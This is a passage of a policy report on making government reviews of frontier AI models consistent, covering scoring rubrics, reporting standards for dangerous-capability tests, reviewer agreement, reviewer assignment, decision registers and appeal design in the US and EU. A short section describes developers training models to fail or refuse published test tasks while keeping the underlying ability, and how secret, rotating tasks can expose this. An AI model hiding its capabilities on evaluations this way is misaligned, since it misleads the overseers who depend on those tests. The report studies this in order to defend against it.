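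Few of these definitions are precise enough to use as scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, and their overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

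### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

Reviewers need good evidence to apply a rubric well. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies and research before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Each of its 28 items has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit. Under STREAM, a report should include the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and how closely human graders agreed. It should also state how long staff had to consider the results and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

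A rubric item that is especially useful against inconsistency is whether developers state which results would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit if they also state whether they registered this beforehand, for example with a government institute. A hypothetical rule could move a model up a risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as improving novices' performance by 30 percentage points. If the rule is registered beforehand, nobody can adjust the threshold after seeing whose model has crossed it.

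*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 items, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were only partly satisfied. No report satisfied the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

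They also show why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's creators asked for all the correct answers, which is harder, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. A reviewer with only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

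STREAM doesn't address hacking, the only ability that determines coverage under the American order, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) looked for reporting standards across eleven kinds of security research and found none for evaluating language models. STREAM also grades only the report, so a developer can earn full marks for clearly describing a weak test.

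### Whether graders agree

The best evidence on how often reviewers agree about AI companies comes from a yearly transparency index, in which two researchers independently answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company. They agreed on 85.2 percent of answers in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and on 89.4 percent in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2023 edition reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that the researchers would have agreed on about 55 percent of answers by chance alone.

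That is good agreement, but the questions concern what a company has disclosed. Judging how dangerous a model is will be harder. Agreement can also vary a lot within one rubric. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), two people graded the answers of an AI system for local government. Their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.97 on toxicity and on whether the system refused a request, but only about 0.65 on conciseness and on one of the safety measures. An AI grader mostly matched the people but gave much lower scores for conciseness. An agency should therefore test agreement on each dimension separately and rewrite the dimensions on which its reviewers disagree.

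Grades for safety policies are less reassuring. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the scores, revising until few disagreements remained. This may improve the scores, but it can't show how often independent graders would agree. The study acknowledges that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always sharp. SaferAI, which published the study, had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this, however, and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

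In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade companies from A to F, and each decides how much weight to give the evidence. The institute publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed that Anthropic deserved a C+ or split between B and D. A government agency should publish the spread of grades, even if it withholds the reviewers' names.

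Rankings also depend on what a rubric measures. SaferAI's study gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI's study counted only written policies, while AI Lab Watch also counted what companies did. Both rubrics may still have been applied consistently across companies.

### How rubrics fail

A developer may train its model to fail or refuse the tasks in a published test without removing the underlying ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and AI companies that have tried many versions of a model to find one that suits a particular benchmark. The agency should publish the scale and a sample task but keep the other tasks secret and replace them often. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has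 begun to grade models on exclusive data in some areas. If a model does much worse on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, testers should suspect that its developer has prepared it for the old ones.

Thresholds also go out of date, since the best models' hacking time horizon quadruples in about nine months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, warns that governments can entrench ineffective policies by acting too early, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. Anchors based on results, such as breaking into a patched network, last longer than benchmark scores because those results remain dangerous after models have mastered a particular test. The agency should still review the rubric on fixed dates, perhaps every six months.

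Regular revision makes it easier to weaken a threshold just as a developer is about to cross it. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if they approached their own danger thresholds. xAI's draft policy contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, but the final policy left them out. An agency can guard against this by giving reasons for each change, applying it only to later models, and rescoring a few old models to show whether the new version is stricter.

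A fixed rule can treat unlike cases alike. Anderson and colleagues warn that sentencing guidelines may have created unwarranted uniformity, which a comparison between judges can't detect. Two models with the same hacking scores may deserve different treatment if one is going only to hospitals' security teams. If such cases are common, the agency should add the type of customer to the rubric. If they are rare, reviewers can simply depart from the rubric in writing. Federal judges departed from the guidelines in about 10 to 12 percent of cases because the case was unusual. If reviewers depart much more often than that, the rubric probably leaves out something important.

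Restricting one official's discretion can give more power to another. Under the guidelines, prosecutors could still choose charges that carried a high minimum sentence, and Yang found that this was a prominent source of sentencing differences. In the American AI regime, the equivalent power belongs to whoever decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for coverage and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they are a better safeguard against technical mistakes than against political pressure. Officials should also have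 to give written reasons for leaving a model out.

Reviewers can also choose the decision they want and then find scores to support it. Something similar happened in sentencing, where the prosecution and defense often agreed on the facts that determined the range, or on the range itself. The sentence could then comply with the guidelines even if the facts were wrong. Fitting scores to a decision is harder when a different person scores each dimension, because no one controls the total, and when every score requires a recorded test result. A determined group could still coordinate. Totals that cluster just above or below the hold line would be a warning sign, but with a few dozen models a year, the pattern would take a long time to appear.

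### Publishing a rubric when the benchmark is classified

The American benchmark is classified, and some of it should be. The tasks may reveal unpatched flaws or the government's own methods of attack, and developers who saw them could train against them. But it wouldn't help an attacker to learn that the government holds models that can break into a fully patched network, since attackers already know such a model would be useful.

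The agency could therefore publish the dimensions, the meaning of each score, the minimum elicitation, the rule for combining scores and the number of tasks, along with the scores of several older models. A developer could then compare its new model with the older ones and estimate its scores without seeing the tasks. If the agency places a hold on a model, it could release the score on each dimension and a general reason, and give the full evidence to the developer's staff who have security clearances.

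Outsiders would still have to trust that the secret tasks match the public descriptions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers with sensitive results show them to an independent third party, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen them. A government could do the same with its secret tasks. Before testing begins, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. An inspector with clearance could later confirm that two companies' models had been given the same test, even if the tasks stayed secret.

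## Assigning reviewers, checking decisions and sharing the rules

Even with a good rubric, an agency has to decide who reviews each model, who checks the result and how much to tell developers. There is little evidence on these choices, and most of it comes from other fields. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on seven ways to make officials' decisions better and more consistent. They concluded that methods used during the work, such as peer review and monitoring, seem to do better than audits and appeals afterward. But few of the studies were rigorous, and randomized trials found no effect far more often than observational studies did, so some of these methods are probably less effective than the literature suggests.

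### Who reviews which model

A reviewer who has tested all of one developer's models knows its software and can set up a good test quickly. That is a real advantage when the choice of harness can change a score by 30 points. But if that reviewer is strict, the developer faces the same strictness every time. Suppose reviewers' strictness varies with a standard deviation of L. A developer with a permanent reviewer will typically see its scores shifted by about L, up or down, on every model. If it submits five models a year and a different reviewer handles each, the average shift is typically only

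L/√5 = 0.45L

Drawing reviewers at random doesn't make any single decision more accurate, but it keeps one person's strictness from becoming one company's permanent disadvantage.

Random assignment also makes favors harder to arrange. Ho and Sherman recount that in the 1980s, inspectors' repeated dealings with the same businesses led to the indictment of over half of New York City's health department for extortion. The department then began assigning inspectors at random. A model review agency could get most of both benefits by having a specialist who knows the developer's software set up the test and randomly chosen reviewers score the results.

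Reviewers should not review models made by a company where they recently worked or own shares, or by its close rivals, because holding back a competitor also helps the company. In a small agency, this rule can exclude many of the qualified people. Conflicts of interest are a practical concern because Anthropic has promised to lend technical staff to the government. Those employees could usefully explain how Anthropic's model works, but they shouldn't score any company's model.

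The case for limiting reviewers' later employment is weaker. Yang's FDA thesis found signs of leniency only among senior reviewers who later joined drug companies, and a large study of bank supervisors, described below, found no evidence that such moves explain leniency. A long ban would also deter testers who could work for an AI company instead. A narrower rule seems better. Senior officials who decide on holds would wait a year before joining a company they have judged, while testers would only have to disclose job discussions and step aside during them.

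Who pays outside testers may matter more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors often underreported pollution when factories paid them directly. Ho and Sherman describe a two-year randomized trial there in which paying auditors from a central pool reduced the underreporting, and more plants cut their pollution. If a government relies on private testing firms, it should pay them itself, perhaps from a fee on all developers.

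### One reviewing body or several

American banks provide unusually good evidence on what happens when two agencies apply the same rules. After a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Both used the same 1 (best) to 5 rating, called CAMELS, which covers six subjects, including capital, loan quality and management. They alternated on a fixed schedule regardless of a bank's condition, so any consistent difference between their ratings must come from the supervisors.

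*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Each bank's federal supervisor was either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

| Banks that alternated between | Downgrades by the federal supervisor | Upgrades by the federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and state | 73% | 35% |
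| FDIC and state | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 45% |

When a bank switched from a state to a federal supervisor, its rating worsened by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. State supervisors then reversed some of the downgrades, so average ratings alternately worsened and improved. The gap between federal and state ratings appeared in all six subjects but was largest for management, which leaves the most room for judgment.

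Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to their smaller budgets and staffs. The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and a bank with a larger gap between its two ratings was more likely to fail later. But a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures, so these findings don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

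The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers formal comments on an earlier version of the study. It objected to some of the data and to the fact that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies being compared. That is a fair concern, but a fixed calendar and a simple count of downgrades leave fairly little room for bias.

CAISI and the NSA might differ similarly, since CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business and the NSA focuses mostly on attacks. Training wouldn't remove a difference in priorities. If the two took turns reviewing models, developers who submitted in the same month could face different standards. Developers would also adapt to their reviewers. Some banks seem to have tidied their accounts before a federal examination, and the mortgage lender Countrywide changed regulators in 2007 after its existing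 ones began scrutinizing it more closely.

Before the 1994 law, federal and state supervisors oversaw banks together, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was significantly more lenient when they took turns. The best arrangement for AI models is probably for one body to decide, using one threshold, while a second runs its own tests and reports its scores to the first. This costs more than taking turns. But politicians can control a single body more easily, and having a second one outside its chain of command makes it harder for them to bury or invent a result. The US has asked companies to keep new models from Britain's institute until US agencies have tested them, which weakens that check.

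### A second reviewer

The best evidence for having colleagues check each other comes from a trial with food inspectors in King County, Washington (Ho 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*). Half the inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks working in pairs. Both inspectors in a pair scored the same premises separately, then compared their results. They disagreed about 60 percent of the time. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias 2019) reports that they often cited different violations even when they agreed about the risks.

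The county used these disagreements to find confusing parts of the health code, then wrote guidance and held weekly training sessions about them. Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups did alone. Inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations, and the differences between them appeared to shrink. Ho explains in a shorter account that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. Many inspectors liked learning from colleagues, though managers had worried that they would resent the checks.

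The trial combined paired visits, meetings and new guidance, so it can't show which of them worked. More recorded violations also don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections, and Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial differences between inspectors remained. Still, the county kept the method and now uses it monthly or every two months for all its inspectors. The equivalent for AI models would be to have two reviewers score the same test results separately, though this wouldn't reveal differences in elicitation.

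The patent office tried second review on a much larger scale. In 2000, it began requiring a second review of every business-method application that an examiner wanted to allow, according to *Administrative Patent Levers*, a law review article. It extended the practice, known as "second pair of eyes", to all technologies in May 2005. Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice* puts the error rate among allowed applications at 5.3 percent in fiscal 2004 and 4.6 percent in 2005, with further declines over the next three years.

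This is weak evidence that second review worked, because the office had no comparison group and was already running a broader quality campaign, and the expanded program covered only the last few months of fiscal 2005. The drawbacks are clearer. *Patent Examination Priorities* points out that a second look uses time that examiners could spend on the backlog, and IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) blames the program for extraordinary delays. The office concluded that it couldn't keep up such intensive reviews for long and began to focus on applications with warning signs.

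By 2005, the second review of business method patent applications had become a meeting where the examiner explained to senior colleagues why the patent should be allowed, according to Patently-O (2005). This is quicker, but colleagues who hear the argument for approval first are no longer reviewing the application independently.

The patent office also checked only approvals, which makes decisions stricter without necessarily making them more consistent. Suppose each of two reviewers has an 84 percent chance of being right about a model, and both must agree to release it. Adding the second reviewer lowers the chance of release from 16 percent to about 3 percent if the model is dangerous, and from 84 percent to 71 percent if it is safe. Two such pairs would disagree about the safe model 41 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for two single reviewers. An agency that wants consistency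 should have second reviewers check some holds and some releases, and average the reviewers' scores rather than give each reviewer a veto.

### Calibration meetings and noise audits

In a calibration meeting, reviewers discuss cases they have already scored separately and agree on how to treat similar ones. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss sentences. According to Ho, one of the Detroit judges reported that the meetings affected a third of their sentencing decisions. This suggests that the judges listened to each other, but it doesn't show that their sentences became more alike. Discussion doesn't always help. In the sihek study, most of the experts' estimates were no closer together in the second round.

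Meetings are most likely to help if they end in a written rule, as in King County. The agency also needs to check whether reviewers follow the rule, for example by having them all score the same set of past files a few months later. A regular noise audit of this kind takes each reviewer perhaps a day or two a year.

Reviewers have to see the results of checks on their decisions. An inspector general found that most Social Security judges never learned how their decisions had fared in quality reviews. The agency should show reviewers their own scores next to their colleagues', without publishing a ranking. It should not reward reviewers for agreeing with each other, because they could earn the reward by guessing what everyone else will write.

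### Decisions as precedent

An agency becomes more consistent if its reviewers know what it did last time and have to explain any change. It should write down its reasons for every release and every hold, and publish a redacted register of these decisions. Each entry would give the model version, the body that led the review, the testing budget, the score on each dimension, the decision and how many days it took. The agency could leave out working exploits and company secrets, and delay an entry until the developer has fixed any flaw it describes.

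The register makes another rule possible. If two models' total scores are equal or one point apart and only one model gets a hold, the agency must name the fact that separates them. If this rule had existed in June 2026, officials would have had to explain why they shut down Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale, and the next developer could have learned from the explanation.

There is little direct evidence that registers make decisions more consistent, and publicity can backfire. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable improvement in how restaurants handled food. The inspectors had apparently become reluctant to record violations that would publicly harm a business. Reviewers might similarly avoid issuing holds if a regime published only those, so the register should include releases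 too.

Precedent can also preserve mistakes. Reviewers who were too lenient with the first model of a new kind shouldn't have to repeat the error for the next one. The agency should be free to overrule an earlier decision as long as it says so and applies the new standard to every later model.

### Access to the rules

In September 2026, more than 25 organizations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish its review framework. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argued that secrecy helps the largest companies stay ahead.

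Hale (2026) reported on September 3, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies for records. The government soon produced 132 pages, almost completely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel expected to agree on a schedule for further releases, but the framework was still secret in November.

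The administration has given little public explanation. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which notes that the June order classifies the benchmarking process and doesn't require the framework to be published. Companies may speak more openly in private, and there is a risk of training for a test, but these concerns justify keeping only the companies' submissions and the test tasks secret. Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, and publishing most of those requirements would reveal nothing about the tests.

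Small developers suffer most from the secrecy. A secure test environment with detailed access logs costs roughly the same whether a company has one model or ten. A company that learns of the requirement late may have to postpone its launch. Developers of open-weight models are exempt for now but have to guess how long that will last. Publishing the rules wouldn't make compliance less expensive, so the agency should also lend small companies a secure environment for the review. When any developer asks what a rule means, the agency should publish the answer.

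### Random noise and deliberate interference

These procedures deal with both random errors by reviewers and instructions from their superiors. When an agency averages reviewers' scores, the random errors partly cancel, but the effect of an instruction remains because it shifts every score in the same direction.

Suppose a model is safe, with a risk below the threshold by one standard deviation of a reviewer's error. Averaging three reviewers' scores instead of relying on one cuts the chance of a hold from 16 percent to 4 percent. Now suppose a senior official dislikes the developer and gets every reviewer to raise their score by one and a half standard deviations. A single reviewer would hold the model 69 percent of the time, and a panel of three would hold it 81 percent of the time. The panel makes the official's preferred result more likely and also makes it look more credible.

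| Measure | Random noise | Deliberate favor or hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several reviewers | Reduces it | Does nothing about orders from above |
| Calibration meetings | Probably reduce it | Can spread a superior's opinion |
| Drawing reviewers by lot | Spreads it more evenly among developers | Stops officials and companies from choosing the reviewer |
| Recusal and job limits | Little effect | Remove some personal motives |
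| A second body outside the chain of command | Reduces it if the agency averages the scores | Makes a false result harder to sustain |
| Written reasons and a register | Help reviewers find and correct it | Expose unexplained differences |
| Publishing the rules | Reduces guessing about what words mean | Ends the advantage of private briefings |

None of these measures helps if officials can ignore the review. Even a fair testing team could not have prevented the export control order against Fable 5. A government that wants consistent treatment has to require a finding from the reviewing body before it imposes any lasting hold, whichever law it uses. It could still allow a short emergency hold while the reviewers work.

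### A minimum package for 20 reviews a year

A body that handles about 20 reviews a year could start with the following rules:

- One body decides on every hold, using a published rubric and a single threshold.
- For each model, two reviewers drawn by lot score the results separately before they talk. Anyone with a recent tie to the developer or a close rival steps aside.
- The body logs every contact about a pending review from a company or a senior official.
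- It publishes a redacted entry for each decision and explains any case in which like models end differently.
- Every three months, all reviewers score the same two old files, some with the developer's name changed, and then meet to discuss the differences.
- No emergency hold lasts more than ten days without a written finding.
- A second team repeats eight of the year's 20 reviews from the start, with its own test.

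The eight duplicates should cover four models chosen at random and the four whose first scores are closest to the threshold. The random ones are necessary because a team that completely misses a dangerous ability will score the model too low for it to be picked as a close case. The second team shouldn't know the first team's scores or why it is testing the model.

Suppose two teams would split on 35 percent of the close models and 15 percent of the random ones, which is roughly in line with the earlier estimates. The chance of at least one split during the year is

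1 − 0.65⁴ × 0.85⁴ = 0.91

So the body would very probably have at least one real disagreement to study each year. But it would know its overall rate of disagreement only roughly, because after three years it would have just 12 random duplicates, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

If a team needs a month for each model, eight duplicate reviews would occupy one extra team for eight months. A body without the staff for this could repeat only the four random reviews, but its chance of seeing a split in a given year would fall to 48 percent.

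## Designing an appeal

Duplicate reviews show an agency how often its teams disagree, but they don't help a developer whose model is already on hold. That developer needs an appeal, in which someone else looks at the decision and can change it. The United States has no appeals process designed for AI models, so a developer challenging a hold has to rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

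### What a developer can do in the United States

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious" (roughly, made without sound reasons). But the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that act's rules on both procedure and court review, so a judge can't simply ask whether the Commerce Department had good reasons for its order against Fable 5.

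A company can still claim that the department acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, but this rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company contested its place on a list of firms that generally can't receive American exports. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy. The court ruled against the company and, quoting an earlier decision, called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". FedEx lost a similar case, and the law journal article *Contrary to National Security* suggests that FedEx's argument might have done better under the ordinary standard of review.

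Lawyers have raised serious objections to the Fable 5 order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreign nationals. It also doubts that using Fable 5 counts as an export, because the department's rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a customer who sends a prompt gets only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal basis plausible on its face but shares the doubt about remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

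Some of these objections may be of little use in court because they depend on the department's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit questioned whether an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own rules. A broader argument is that Congress never gave the executive this power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). Legion invokes the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great importance (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 a week after Legion sued, so the court may never have to rule on this argument. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer on national security, so a developer's chances may be better than the older cases suggest.

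Constitutional claims are more promising, because the exemption covers only the Administrative Procedure Act. On August 27, 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and had denied the company due process. Unless there is real urgency, the government must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing, before making such a designation. A reply could have changed the result here, because the Pentagon's main worry was that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, which Anthropic had no technical means of doing.

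That ruling might not help a developer with a model on hold. It relied on the damage to Anthropic's reputation and its lost right to compete for government work, but an export order doesn't label a company an adversary. Officials would also have claimed urgency in June. Even in this case, the judge rejected Anthropic's separate ultra vires claim, and Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the decision. The ruling came six months after the designation, although an earlier injunction had protected Anthropic until then.

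Developers could also argue that a hold restricts speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that an approval system with good procedural safeguards would probably survive a challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building in First Amendment protections anyway. Those protections might follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there.

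### What a developer can do in the European Union

EU law gives developers a clearer route to appeal. Under the AI Act, the Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to comment before it restricts a model, and it must state its reasons. The developer then has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and either side can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the act.

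The main weakness is that court review is slow. The General Court takes about a year and a half on average, and large competition cases can take far longer. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel did not finally defeat the fine until 2024. Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision. A judge can suspend it temporarily if the company has a plausible case and faces serious, irreparable harm, but EU courts usually treat financial losses as reparable. A developer could therefore win in court long after its model had become obsolete.

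A developer whose model the Commission has classified as having systemic risk can also ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and after at least six months. The Commission's enforcement powers are so new that hardly anyone has experience contesting them.

### How appeals work in other fields

Patent applicants, drug companies and banks can all appeal without going to court first, but they use the opportunity very differently.

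| Appeal | Volume | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected patent applications | Several thousand a year | About a year | The board fully reverses the examiner in roughly a third of its decisions |
| FDA drug decisions | A few dozen a year at most | Target of 30 days at each level | The FDA denies most requests |
| Bank examinations | A handful a year at each agency | Weeks to months at each level | Banks rarely win |

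Patent appeals go to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, whose judges work for the patent office but did not examine the application. A pilot program that began in 2020 offered a decision within six months for an extra $400, so part of the usual wait is time spent in the queue.

At the FDA, a company appeals to the official one level above whoever signed the decision, and can keep appealing up to the head of the drug center. The official relies on the existing file. If the company has new data, the original division has to review it first. These limits keep appeals short, but the people who hear them supervise those who made the decision.

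A 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to offer an independent appeal within the agency. Julie Andersen Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) found that banks seldom appeal and seldom succeed when they do. One likely reason they seldom appeal is that they fear annoying their examiners. The FDIC, one of these agencies, has had trouble deciding how independent the process should be. It gave appeals to a new independent office in 2021, then returned them to a committee drawn from its own leadership in 2022.

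Reversal rates depend on which cases people appeal, so they don't show that patent examiners are wrong a third of the time and bank examiners hardly ever. Suppose an agency imposes 100 holds, 20 of them wrong, and an appeal panel never makes a mistake. If developers appeal ten of the wrong holds and ten of the right ones, the panel reverses half of the cases it hears. If the agency quietly lifts eight of the ten wrong holds under appeal before the panel decides, the reversal rate falls to 2 in 12, or 17 percent, even though the agency's original error rate is still 20 percent.

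A low reversal rate can also mean that the panel defers too much, so an agency should estimate its error rate from its random duplicate reviews instead.

### Who decides, and whether to start afresh

The official who imposed a hold shouldn't hear the appeal, because granting it means admitting a mistake. A court is more independent, but few judges can tell whether testers used a suitable harness. With only a few holds a year, a small part-time panel would probably be enough, perhaps two technical specialists and a retired judge, all serving fixed terms. Developers could then take legal and constitutional claims to a court, which should always be the same one so that differences between judges don't add to the system noise.

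It seems fairest to let the panel ignore the first decision and start afresh. But the panel makes random errors too, and only developers with a model on hold would use it. Suppose a model's risk is one standard deviation of a reviewer's error away from the threshold, the panel is as accurate as the first reviewer, and developers appeal every hold. Without an appeal, the reviewer wrongly holds a safe model 16 percent of the time and wrongly releases a dangerous one equally often. If the panel starts afresh, a safe model stays on hold only if both make the same mistake:

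0.16 × 0.16 = 0.03

A dangerous model gets out if either makes a mistake:

0.16 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.29

The panel could instead average its own score with the original one.

| Procedure | Safe model wrongly held | Dangerous model wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 16% | 16% |
| Panel starts afresh | 3% | 29% |
| Panel averages its score with the first | 5% | 19% |
| Every model gets a second score, and the agency averages the two | 8% | 8% |

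Averaging the first score with the panel's own prevents most wrongful holds and adds far fewer wrongful releases than starting afresh. If the first score is invalid, for example because the testers had the wrong version of the model, the panel should discard it. A panel that otherwise deferred completely to the first score would correct such procedural mistakes but wouldn't help a developer who had been assigned an unusually strict reviewer.

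The panel shouldn't reconsider the threshold itself. If it could, a developer with a good lawyer might get a more permissive threshold than a rival that didn't appeal.

### What evidence the developer sees

A developer can't contest a hold without knowing what it was based on. At a minimum, it should get the score on each dimension of the rubric, the test settings, the records of the runs that produced the high scores, and the reasons for the hold.

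Some of this will be secret. Congress addressed the same problem in 2024, when it changed the law on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (D.C. Circuit, 2026). That law now requires a stated justification for each company on the unclassified part of the list and provides for classified information in court. An AI law could do the same. If a developer has no staff with security clearances, an independent lawyer with a clearance could argue for it. British courts use such "special advocates" in some national security cases. The advocates usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the people they represent, so they are a poor substitute for letting the developer see it.

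Claims of unequal treatment need more evidence, because a developer would have to compare its own file with a rival's, and the rival's file will contain trade secrets. The panel should therefore read both files itself and publish whether the models had similar scores and what justified any difference in the decisions.

If the developer changes its safeguards after the hold, the new version should go back to the original reviewers, as new drug data does at the FDA. Otherwise the panel would be judging a different product from the one the reviewers assessed.

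### How fast an appeal must be

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review and plans to release it on day 30, but the reviewers impose a hold that day. The developer appeals at once and wins. The table compares the developer's delay with the estimated three-to-six-month lead over Chinese models. It also includes a fix that takes 19 days, as with Fable 5.

| What happens | Release | Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
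|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day appeal succeeds | Day 40 | 10 days | 11% | 5% |
| Developer fixes the safeguards | Day 49 | 19 days | 21% | 10% |
| 30-day appeal succeeds | Day 60 | 30 days | 33% | 16% |
| 90-day appeal succeeds | Day 120 | 90 days | 99% | 49% |

A developer that can fix the problem in 19 days has no reason to wait for a 90-day appeal, even if it is certain to win. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China. A 90-day appeal would impose the same delay on any company that contested a hold.

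Even a ten-day appeal isn't worth much if there is a quick fix. Suppose the developer works on the fix during the appeal and the fix would end the hold after 19 days. Winning the appeal would save nine days, so a one-in-three chance of winning saves three days on average. The appeal is more valuable if the dispute is about what the model can do, which a new classifier may not settle. If the hold would otherwise last 90 days, the same chance of winning saves about 27 days on average. Developers should be allowed to work on a fix and appeal at the same time, without the fix counting as an admission.

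Ten days isn't enough to repeat a month of testing, so the developer would have to name the scores it disputes, and the panel could rerun only those tests. Rasser suggests a similar 72-hour review for emergencies, which would check one specific claim against test results the agency already has.

### Whether the hold stays in force

Whether the hold should continue during the appeal depends partly on whether a mistake could be undone. The hold should stay in force if the developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them once they are out. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the agency could let a limited group of vetted customers use it until the panel decides. The agency would also need to forbid the developer from expanding access in the meantime.

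A recall is harder, because customers already depend on the model. The panel should decide within a few days whether existing customers can keep using it with extra monitoring. Rasser proposes a scale of responses, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. With such a scale, a developer can win a milder restriction without proving that its model is harmless.

### What a successful appeal changes

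The panel should be able to lift a hold, narrow it, or send the case back for more testing with a deadline. Without the deadline, a developer could win the appeal and still spend months waiting. The decision should also go into the public register, so the next developer benefits without having to appeal.

Unequal treatment needs a different remedy. If a developer shows that a rival's equally dangerous model is already on sale, approving the developer's model too would be consistent but might be reckless. The rival's approval may have been the mistake, so the panel should be able to send that approval back to the reviewers.

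### Correcting approvals that were too lenient

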